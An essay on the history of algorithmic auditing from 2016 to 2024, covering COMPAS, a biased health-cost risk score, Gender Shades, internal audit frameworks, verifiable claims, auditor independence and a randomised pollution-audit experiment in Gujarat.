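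Outsiders did not know what went into the score. Researchers assumed that it used all 137 items on the COMPAS questionnaire until Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of them are not used to predict risk. The company could have ended much of this argument by publishing the formula.

### A health program that predicted costs

An audit in American health care centred on the choice of what to predict. Hospitals use commercial risk scores to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors were asked to consider anyone above the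 55th.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The program predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more, and did not use race as an input. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors help explain the difference.

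This program would have passed a test like Northpointe's, because Black and white patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared how sick the patients were. In a simulation that gave equally sick patients an equal chance of qualifying, the Black share of automatically qualifying patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause because they worked with a hospital that used the program. Besides the scores, they had the program's inputs, knew what it predicted, and could follow what happened to the patients. In effect, a customer had given them grey-box access, which they used to train models of their own. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

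The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together they tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%. The change was experimental, and the published study reports only a hope of including it in a later version. Still, the experiment suggests that the manufacturer could have avoided most of the bias by choosing a better target to predict.

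### Gender Shades and the re-test

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a face as male or female. The companies sold the software to developers, so the researchers could test it through the same service customers used. None of the three companies documented how accurate it was on existing benchmark image sets.

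Customers would have learned little from those benchmarks anyway about the systems' accuracy on darker-skinned people. In the two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, about 80% and 86% of the subjects had lighter skin. They built a more balanced benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels.

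Overall, the three products were correct between about 88% and 94% of the time. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM. Worse photographs from the African parliaments might have explained the difference, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where picture quality was consistent and members had a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern, and every error Microsoft's product made on these pictures involved a darker-skinned woman.

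The researchers sent their results to each company in December 2017, without identifying the others, and named all three publicly in February 2018. The procedure resembles the way security researchers warn a software company about a flaw before announcing it. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the test again on the three companies and added Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named. The table gives the gap in error rates between the worst- and best-served groups, in percentage points:

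| Company | Named in 2018 | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

The response to *Gender Shades* is the main early evidence that a public audit can change products. All three companies it named released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results, and these versions improved most for darker-skinned women. The audit very likely contributed, given the timing and the fact that IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates.

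It is unclear how much difference the audit made, because the companies it named were not chosen at random. Buolamwini and Gebru picked large companies with prominent products, and these companies may have had more money to fix their products and more reputation to lose. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had already engaged publicly with the study, so the audit had influenced Kairos to some extent without naming it. Neither company had a score from 2017, so both may have been improving too. The comparison shows that the unnamed companies had large gaps in August 2018, but not that they had improved more slowly than the named ones.

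The companies also knew what the test looked like. The researchers had not shared the photographs, but *Gender Shades* contained enough information for a company to rebuild the benchmark, and IBM reported results on its own replica. A company could have tuned its product to similar pictures without improving it much on others. Results can also depend heavily on the scoring. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%.

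Even a real improvement at classifying gender might not carry over to other tasks. A later US government study tested how well 189 face recognition algorithms could tell whether two pictures showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. False matches are more dangerous when police are looking for a suspect. IBM tried to make its training data more diverse by building a dataset from Flickr photographs, but the people in them had never agreed to be included.

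### What outside tests could not provide

Outsiders could usually show that a system treated groups differently, but not which decision inside the company had caused it. After the re-test, Raji and Buolamwini inferred from company statements that more diverse training data had helped, but they could not see the data or rule out other changes. They also could not tell who had approved the earlier versions, or whether anyone had checked them on darker-skinned women before release. Answering those questions required access to company records, which is one reason researchers soon turned to audits inside companies.

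Testers who ran scraping or sock-puppet audits in these years also risked prosecution. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, unauthorised access to a computer could be a crime, and a website's operator could largely define what was authorised. Sandvig and colleagues cite Andrew Auernheimer, who was sentenced in 2013 to about three and a half years in prison after collecting data from AT&T's public website. An appeals court later overturned his conviction, but a lawyer still advised one of Sandvig's co-authors that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Some academic associations also told researchers to obey websites' terms of service, so a platform could make a study hard to publish by forbidding it. Sandvig and colleagues wanted exceptions for research in the public interest, and public money for regular audits. Researchers' legal protection has changed since then.

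The companies had no general duty to respond. Northpointe could dismiss ProPublica's findings and keep its formula secret. The health program's manufacturer cooperated voluntarily, and the researchers worked on the remedy without pay. When Scientific American sought comment on the study for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight of the top US health insurers and two major hospitals declined. The study had not named the program or its developer, so patients who read about the study could not tell whether their hospital used the program.

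## From ethical principles to audits inside companies, 2017 to 2021

While outsiders were testing deployed systems, companies, governments and professional bodies were writing ethical principles for AI. Google published its set in June 2018. The Partnership on AI asks its members, who include many of the most prominent technology companies, to uphold eight "tenets". *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) reviewed this work for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research. The review drew on more than 100 academic papers, policy documents, press articles, and three workshops that the researchers held with at least twenty experts at each. Some of the researchers had helped to develop a well-known set of principles, so their criticism was sympathetic.

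### Three complaints about AI ethics

Their first complaint was that the central concepts are unclear. A statistician calls a sample biased if it does not represent the population, while a lawyer usually means prejudice against a group. A dataset can therefore be unbiased in the statistical sense and still record a great deal of prejudice. Fairness also has several meanings. A fair health-care algorithm might be one that produces equal outcomes for all patients, does the most for the worst-off, or makes allowance for bad luck but not for free choices. The last definition requires someone to decide whether smoking is a free choice. An auditor told only to check for fairness could pass or fail the same program, depending on the definition used.

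Whittlestone and colleagues also thought that writers neglected tensions between values. Almost everyone can agree that AI should be beneficial and respect privacy, but that does not help a hospital that is short of money and could get a better diagnostic program by giving a company its patients' records. They singled out four tensions for research:

- accurate predictions and fair treatment
- personalised services and solidarity between citizens
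- better public services and people's control over their own data
- convenience and human dignity

Some of these conflicts are true dilemmas, in which more of one value always means less of the other. The choice between ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards of fairness was one. Other conflicts exist only because of present technology or a tight deadline, and a company may claim it has to sacrifice privacy when it hasn't looked for an alternative. For true dilemmas, Whittlestone and colleagues recommended public deliberation, for example in citizens' forums, and warned against leaving the choice to cost-benefit analysis.

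Whittlestone and colleagues also complained about a lack of evidence. In most of the technical journals and conferences they surveyed, fewer than 1% of the papers from 2017 dealt directly with ethical or social effects. Much of the debate relied on journalists' case studies and invented scenarios, and nobody knew how typical these were. Whittlestone's group wanted researchers to map the uses and effects of AI sector by sector, but recognised that companies and public bodies might not disclose the information.

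They say much less about accountability. They list it as a common concern and point out that organisations disagree about where it belongs: the Partnership on AI grouped it with fairness and transparency, while DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, grouped it with governance. They include it among the terms researchers still need to clarify, but they do not define it or propose audits. The closest they come to a mechanism is the remark that principles can provide "an informal means of holding people and organisations accountable". Their example is the researchers who publicly promised not to work on autonomous weapons.

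A promise to follow ethical principles gives critics a standard to cite. But nobody has to explain a breach to anyone in particular, and a vague principle is very hard to breach. Several groups of researchers tried to narrow these gaps.

### Proving that an agency followed its rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) begins with the problem that publishing a rule does not prove it was followed. A traveller pulled aside for an airport search may still wonder whether the rule picked her or an official did, even if she can read the rule. Publication can also do harm, because tax cheats could learn how to avoid an inspection, and the data behind decisions about other people are often private.

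The group, which included computer scientists and lawyers, also had limited faith in testing. A form with only 30 yes-or-no questions can be filled in more than a billion (2³⁰) ways. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs learns little about the sets of answers she has not tried, even those that differ from a tested set by a single answer. Reading the code helps, but Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program behaves in a given way. Logs of what the program did are useful only if nobody has altered them.

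Randomness makes oversight even harder. The US diversity visa lottery, for example, awards a limited number of visas at random. A corrupt official could rerun the lottery software until a friend won, and that result would look like any other random draw.

Kroll and colleagues wanted designers to build the evidence into such systems from the start. Their basic aim was "procedural regularity", meaning that an agency fixes its rules in advance and applies them consistently in every case. The method relies on two tools from cryptography. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the public cannot read what is inside, and the agency cannot change it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without telling them anything else. A simplified version for the visa lottery would work like this:

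1. Before anyone applies, the agency fixes its rule *f* and a secret random number *s*. It publishes the commitment *c* = *H*(*f*, *s*, *r*), where *r* is extra random data that prevents guessing. Anyone can compute the function *H*, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from *c*, or find a different rule that gives the same *c*.
2. Each applicant submits her data *x* and gets a receipt, which is a similar commitment to those data.
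3. After applications close, a public event such as a televised draw produces another random number, *p*. The agency could not have known *p* when it chose *s*, so it could not have picked an *s* that favours a friend.
4. The program computes the applicant's result, *y* = *f*(*x*, *s*, *p*). Running it again gives the same answer.
5. The agency publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule and secret number inside *c*, together with the data behind her receipt and the public number *p*, produce *y*.
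6. The applicant, or an expert acting for her, checks the proof with a computer. A court that wants to read the rule can order the agency to reveal *f*, *s* and *r*, and can recompute *c* to make sure that they are the originals.

Other researchers have since adapted the idea to secret surveillance orders. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to what they have done and prove in zero knowledge that their actions are consistent. The public can also see overall statistics without learning who is under investigation.

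Such a proof could have settled part of the argument over COMPAS. Northpointe could have proved that it used the same formula to score every defendant while keeping the formula secret. The proof would not have detected a clerk's mistake in entering the number of previous arrests, because it does not check whether the recorded data are correct.

A proof that a rule was applied consistently does not show that the rule is good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. The health program that used medical costs to stand in for illness could have passed, since it treated every patient's predicted costs alike. The same tools can prove some other properties, such as that a lender's program never uses race. But Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. She is right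 about cases like the health program. Cryptographic proofs are most useful where people already accept the rule but suspect the official of not following it.

### Five stages of an internal audit

Proofs of this kind show that an organisation followed its rule, but not how it chose the rule. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) addressed that earlier stage. Most of the team worked at Google, but Deborah Raji, who had re-tested commercial face-analysis software from outside the companies that made it, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI.

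The accountability gap that Raji and colleagues describe begins during development. The people who build a system find it hard to foresee the harm it will do, and after release it may be impossible to trace a harm to the decision that caused it. Outside auditors usually arrive after the harm has begun. Raji and colleagues therefore proposed that a dedicated team of employees audit a product before it is finished, with the possibility of stopping the project.

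Raji and colleagues borrowed heavily from older industries. American law requires medical device makers to keep a "design history file", which records each stage of development and must include a risk analysis. Aircraft designers use checklists and trace each feature back to a requirement. AI teams tend to work in fast cycles and write less down, so Raji and colleagues expected friction. They describe a proper audit as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

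Their framework has five stages, and each produces documents:

| Stage | What happens | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors establish what the product is for, whom it may affect and which principles apply | Product requirements, statement of principles, ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Auditors find out who is building what, interview them and begin to list possible failures | Map of the people involved, overview of the system, interview records, review of earlier versions |
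| Artifact collection | Auditors gather the development records and chase or write missing ones | Checklist, model cards, datasheets |
| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed | Test results, chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on changes with the engineers | Final risk analysis, plan for fixing problems, design history file, summary report |

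A datasheet records how a dataset was collected and what it is suitable for. A model card records similar information about a trained model, including how well it performs for different groups of people. Timnit Gebru, who had led the work on datasheets, and Margaret Mitchell, who had led the work on model cards, both helped write the audit framework.

These files could have settled questions that the outside testers of face-analysis software had to leave open. They also record who took part in each decision, which weakens the excuse that too many people were involved to hold any one of them responsible.

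### A photo booth and a child-abuse screening tool

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with a fictional consultancy and its two clients. One wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer.

During mapping, the auditors identify a less obvious problem with the design itself, which may exclude people with autism, or people whose culture has different rules about smiling for a photograph, because the camera may not respond to them. When the auditors collect the records, they find that the training pictures come from a public dataset of celebrities' faces. About 78% of the people in it are 45 or younger, and skin tones are split roughly 86 to 14. The model card includes a warning against treating a smile as proof of happiness.

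The auditors organise these worries with failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method in safety engineering. NASA describes it as examining each component while the project is still at the design stage, listing every way it can fail, and tracing the effects through the system. The engineers then rank the failures. In the common version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three scores, as Smartsheet's *FMEA Matrix Document Template* (2024) explains. Raji and colleagues' own risk chart uses only severity and likelihood. Some illustrative scores for the photo booth show what detectability adds:

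| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Severity × likelihood | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The booth stores face images without the customer's consent | 8 | 4 | 3 | 32 | 96 |
| The camera never responds to some customers' expressions | 6 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 192 |
| The camera goes off too early and spoils the picture | 2 | 9 | 1 | 18 | 18 |

Adding the detection score moves the excluded customers ahead of the stored images to the top of the ranking. This is because an engineer can check the storage settings in minutes, while a test on celebrities' photographs would show a high average accuracy and hide the problem. Since the auditors use this ranking to decide what to test, leaving out detectability could steer them away from the failures that ordinary checks miss.

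In the testing stage, the auditors feed the model pictures chosen to confuse it and confirm that it works less well for some groups. They conclude that the booth puts two of the consultancy's principles at risk, fairness and privacy. The engineers might then retrain the model on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off unless a customer switches it on, and explain on the screen how the booth handles pictures. With those changes, the consultancy could approve the product.

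The other client wants a program that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Auditors would test it with varied family profiles to see whether it had learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. Raji and colleagues think the consultancy might reasonably delay or cancel the project.

The screening tool also shows a weakness in multiplying scores. A child's death that scores 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 4 for detection has a product of 80, so it ranks below a frequent paperwork delay that scores 3, 9 and 3, for a product of 81. The scores are also judgements. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* tells team members whose scores are one category apart to average them, and those with a wider split to keep debating until everyone can accept the result. Auditors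 need a separate rule that no project goes ahead with an unresolved risk of death, however low its product.

The framework lets the company choose which products to audit, a question Raji and colleagues deliberately set aside. A company could therefore audit its photo booths thoroughly and never audit the screening tool. The company also chooses the standard, because the auditors test the product against the company's own principles. Raji and colleagues accept that such principles are vague, and that engineers will want to know how close the error rates must be. They hope the field will develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but they do not propose any.

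### Impact assessments

Planners had long used social impact assessments, like the one in the scoping stage, to forecast how a new development would affect the people living nearby. Raji and colleagues ask assessors to identify how a system might change people's health, rights, communities or political life, and to judge how severe the harm would be in that setting. The setting matters because the same image-recognition program carries very different risks when it is used to detect tumours than when it is used to detect cats.

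In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, proposed that public agencies publish an assessment before adopting an automated decision system, invite public comment and let outside researchers review the system over time. Canada's federal government took up part of the idea in 2019. Its departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before using such a system. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and the two highest require a human to make the final decision.

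An assessment gives auditors the written record they need of what the system was supposed to do and whom it might hurt, and the audit can later show whether the assessors' forecasts were right. AI Now's proposed assessment would have reached people outside the agency while they could still object, whereas Raji and colleagues' assessment goes into the company's file.

### Claims that outsiders can check

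*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) tried to make more of a company's internal evidence useful to outsiders. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, then worked at OpenAI and would later lead one of the frontier proposals of 2026. The report examines how far AI developers can make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that other people can check. "Nobody can recover an individual patient's record from this model" is much closer to a verifiable claim than "We take privacy seriously", because an expert can test it by attacking the model.

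The proposed mechanisms fall into three groups:

- **Institutional:** audits by third parties, "red team" exercises in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, rewards for outsiders who report bias or safety problems, and shared records of AI incidents.
- **Software:** audit trails that record how people built and used a system, methods for interpreting what a model does, and techniques for training models without exposing personal data.
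- **Hardware:** secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power that a project uses, and more computing power for academics, who otherwise cannot repeat the companies' experiments.

These mechanisms can support one another. A third-party auditor could use an audit trail to find out which data went into a model, and secure hardware could make the trail harder to forge. The report also recommends a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits.

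*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* treats verifiable claims as only one part of trustworthy development and stresses that laws and their enforcement also matter a great deal. Its main advance over the published principles is that when a developer makes a precise claim, others can show if it is false.

### Ethics-based auditing at AstraZeneca

Nearly all of these proposals came without evidence from a company that had tried them. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) provided some such evidence. It defines ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with moral principles or norms. The entity can be a whole organisation, so an audit may examine how managers approve projects as well as what a program does.

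For 12 months, Mökander and Floridi observed the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit of its AI. Much of the earlier research on such audits had dealt with measurements and ways of displaying them. AstraZeneca's main difficulties were familiar ones of running a large company. Its parts were largely independent, so holding them all to the same standards was hard. The company had to decide what the audit would cover, explain it to staff and get them to change how they worked. Measuring what the audit achieved was also difficult.

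AstraZeneca's experience is useful evidence that a large company can carry out an ethics-based audit, and that better metrics alone will not make one work. It is weak evidence that the audit prevented harm, since the company struggled to measure outcomes. AstraZeneca was also a favourable place to try one. Drug companies deal with quality audits every day, as Raji and colleagues note, so its staff already knew how to keep records for an auditor. A young software company might find the same exercise much harder.

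The researchers also depended on the company's cooperation. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024), a later article about the lessons, had five authors, three of whom were AstraZeneca employees. Their jobs gave them knowledge no outsider could have had, and a reason to present their employer well.

### Auditors who depend on their employer

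The same trade-off lies behind the main objection to internal audits, that the auditors work for the company whose product they are judging. *Auditing LLMs*, by Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, bases the promise of auditing on three ideas: regular, transparent procedures; early action to prevent harm; and the auditor's operational independence, which makes the evaluation more objective and professional. Raji and colleagues' framework does well on procedures and early action but poorly on independence.

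"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" (2020) acknowledges that internal auditors share an interest with the company, and it warns that an audit can turn into reputation management. It advises auditors to be mindful of their own biases and those of the organisation. That may help an auditor who is unconsciously lenient, but it is little use to one who has found a serious fault and whose manager wants to launch within days.

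Internal audits help to control risk in aviation, finance and drug manufacture, where they belong to a larger system of required checks. An internal auditor at a medical-device company can tell her manager that a regulator may ask for the file. Between 2017 and 2021, most AI companies faced no such regulator, so their internal auditors could appeal only to the company's principles and its fear of bad publicity.

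Raji and colleagues also hoped that internal audits would produce documents for outsiders to use. Later evidence suggests that they often do not. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024) reports interviews with 34 people who work in or around such audits in seven countries. It found that the audits, internal and external, tended to lack reporting to outsiders, measures of success and strong involvement by people with a stake in the system. If a report stays inside the company, the only forum is the company's leadership, which is then judging its own conduct.

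Critics soon had a prominent example from Google of what can happen to employees who raise concerns. Gebru and Mitchell co-led the company's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 a manager told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked for an explanation of the review and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions for staying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says the company fired her.

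Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper too late for a proper review and had ignored relevant research. Gebru's supporters thought the company was suppressing criticism of a technology important to its business, and more than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had reportedly been searching her work correspondence for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its security rules by moving confidential files out of the company.

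These departures are an imperfect test of internal auditing, because the dispute with Gebru concerned a research paper and neither woman lost her job over a product audit. Google says it was enforcing its rules on publication and security, as many employers would, while critics say it removed two people whose work it found inconvenient. On either account, Google could decide whether the criticism was good enough to publish and whether the two women could stay without having to persuade anyone outside the company.

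An internal auditor with unwelcome findings would be in much the same position unless someone other than her managers had the right to receive them. Auditors from an outside firm are not the company's employees, but the company may still choose and pay the firm.

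## Who audits the auditors: independence, payment and follow-up, 2021 to 2024

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants. It hired ORCAA, a consultancy headed by Cathy O'Neil, to audit one of its assessments, and HireVue decided what the audit would cover. ORCAA read the company's documents and interviewed people inside and outside it, but did not independently test its models or data. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings.

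The pymetrics audit also caused a dispute, although its auditors did test the code. The company had funded the study, and several of the co-authors were its employees. When pymetrics advertised the result as a "third-party audit", many researchers in the field objected in an open letter.

These disputes led researchers to study the auditors themselves. Deborah Raji co-wrote four of the main studies from these years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be.

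### A survey of the auditors

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini tried to map the whole field of AI auditing in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They listed 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 replies to an anonymous survey. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. Most of these lived in the United States or Europe, with just one each in Africa, Asia and South America, so the results mainly describe professional auditors in rich countries.

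The auditors' most common complaint concerned what happened after they finished. Four in five had recommended changes that the company never made. Forty-three of them also said what they lacked:

| What auditors lacked | Share of auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time | 65% |
| The power to require changes before release | 53% |
| The power to require changes in engineering practice | 51% |
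| Access to reports of harm after release | 42% |
| The ability to publish their findings | 37% |

Many companies did not want an audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, said that some companies' lawyers felt safer not knowing how much their models discriminated. An internal auditor at a social media company had heard managers say that if they looked for a problem they would find one, and would then have to fix it. If that attitude is common, the companies that volunteer for audits are probably not the ones that most need them.

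Few auditors could show their work to outsiders. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods or results, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results, although 82% supported disclosure in principle. O'Neil said that clients wouldn't hire her if she insisted on disclosure. Only 7% of auditors used a standard framework and set of tools, so two firms could audit the same product and measure different things. An outsider couldn't tell which had done the better job.

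Publishing audits did not seem to damage an auditor's reputation. Everyone named as "best in class" by several respondents had published at least one. The list included Buolamwini and Raji, who ran the survey, so it may partly reflect who chose to reply.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations:

- Require independent audits, against clear standards, of both the companies that sell AI systems and those that use them.
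- Tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.
- Make companies disclose the main findings of audits.
- Set up standard ways to report harm, and use the reports in audits.
- Involve the people whom a system is most likely to hurt.
- Evaluate auditors, and consider accrediting them.

Nearly all respondents (95%) supported compulsory audits, although they disagreed about whether to cover every AI system or only high-stakes ones. Auditors would benefit from such a law, but nearly two thirds of the respondents had never done an audit. Most respondents (86%) also thought that the vendor of a biased product and the client who uses it should both be responsible for the bias, which would stop each from sending a rejected applicant to the other.

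Seventy-five respondents ranked accreditation last among their priorities for regulation. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommended considering it, because many auditors doubted their peers' rigour. They warned, however, that accreditation could become a formality or exclude journalists and community groups.

### Tools and access

Auditors had plenty of software for measuring AI systems but much less for obtaining evidence. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 audit tools and reports interviews with 35 people who build or use them. More than 180 of the tools dealt with standards, including 75 statements of principle, and well over 100 measured performance. About a dozen helped people campaign for changes, and only two helped auditors communicate their results.

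The last figure is less alarming than it looks, because an auditor can write up a result without special software. The shortage of tools that give auditors controlled access to a company's models or data is more serious. There were about a dozen, and businesses had built three quarters of them. Auditors can lose this access. One interviewee complained that Twitter and Reddit had begun charging for data that auditors relied on. An auditor at a campaign group said that companies usually let in only people who are willing to say nice things about the technology.

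In the 2022 survey, about half of the second- and third-party auditors lacked access to a system's data or technical details, while no first-party auditor did. Each group had only 11 to 16 people, but the difference is plausible because a contractor sees only what the client chooses to show.

Outsiders who collected their own data still faced legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch. In 2020 a US federal court ruled, in a case Christian Sandvig helped bring, that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that other courts disagreed and that the law remained a constant worry.

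*Outsider Oversight*, which Raji wrote with three colleagues at Stanford, identifies poor access as the most serious weakness in AI auditing. It rejects trade secrecy as an excuse, because auditors in other industries routinely see confidential information. Auditors can also test a product without taking possession of it. For example, the US standards agency NIST tests companies' face recognition models through an interface that protects the models.

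One journalist interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues disagreed, calling inside access a potential "trap" because the company controls what it shows, and preferred to analyse a system's outputs from outside. Outside analysis can expose a harm, as with COMPAS, but can rarely trace its cause inside the company.

### Which audits led to change

In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues collected 341 academic studies published between 2018 and 2022 and compared them with audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. They looked for any changes that followed, such as a redesigned product, a fine, a lawsuit or a new policy.

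Most of the academic work had no identifiable clear effect, though *Gender Shades* was one of the exceptions. Academics often treated an audit as an intellectual exercise and rarely demanded anything of the company. Some form of the word "bias" appeared in about a third of the abstracts on products and models, but "accountability" appeared in only 14%.

Journalists had the most impact. Birhane and colleagues credit ProPublica and The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, with prompting official action, including a settlement that required Facebook to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements. Campaigners often succeeded through the courts. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to the benefits of people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, the legal non-profit Foxglove helped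 stop the Home Office from using an algorithm to sort visa applications.

The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear. HireVue did stop using facial analysis after ORCAA's audit, but by then the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had also complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that auditors achieve more when they name a specific target, make specific demands and work with the people affected. These choices seemed to matter more than whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company, or before or after release.

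The comparison cannot show how much difference any of this made. It covers two of the most successful newsrooms in the field but a broad sample of academic papers, most of which nobody would expect to change a product. Journalists also publicise their successes, while consultants sign confidentiality agreements, so outsiders would not know if a consultant had persuaded a client to drop a harmful feature before release. The cases do show a common route to change, in which auditors' evidence reached a court or an agency that could make the company act on it.

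### Lessons from older industries

Other industries have dealt with compromised auditors for decades. *Outsider Oversight* compares 13 audit schemes, including ones for company accounts, children's toys and nursing homes. In every scheme where companies chose and paid their own third-party auditors, the auditors needed accreditation.

Accreditation is necessary partly because customers can shop around. Car owners who can choose where to have emissions tested tend to stop using stations that fail their cars. Long relationships can also make auditors lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors went easier on places they had inspected before. The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen feared losing the audit and consulting fees it earned from the energy company Enron, and many people think this is why it accepted accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. After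 the scandal, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies.

*Outsider Oversight* proposes a similar board for AI. The board could monitor auditors, set standards for their work, vet those who want access to a company's systems and discipline those who break the rules. It might also forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit, or require companies to change auditors periodically. The evidence for changing auditors is mixed, because a new auditor brings a fresh perspective but has to learn the business.

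The proposal favours training and accreditation through a professional body over government licences, which tend to reduce the number of practitioners without reliably improving their work. Training seems to help. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more consistent.

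A public register would list audit results, at least in summary. One model is the American accounting board, which keeps certain faults in an audit firm's work private if the firm corrects them within 12 months. A similar rule for AI audits seems reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it would be a poor one for a biased hiring program, because the people the program had already rejected would never find out about the bias.

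### A randomised experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from audits of industrial pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator.

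The scheme already had some of the safeguards that reformers recommend for AI. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. The low price suggests that some auditors skipped some measurements.

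The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

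The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated readings at a sample of those plants too, which allowed a comparison between what auditors reported and what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys. These are the approximate shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
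| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the independent engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

The new rules therefore removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Under the old rules, auditors seem to have made up numbers that would not attract attention. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so differences between honest and dishonest firms do not explain the improvement.

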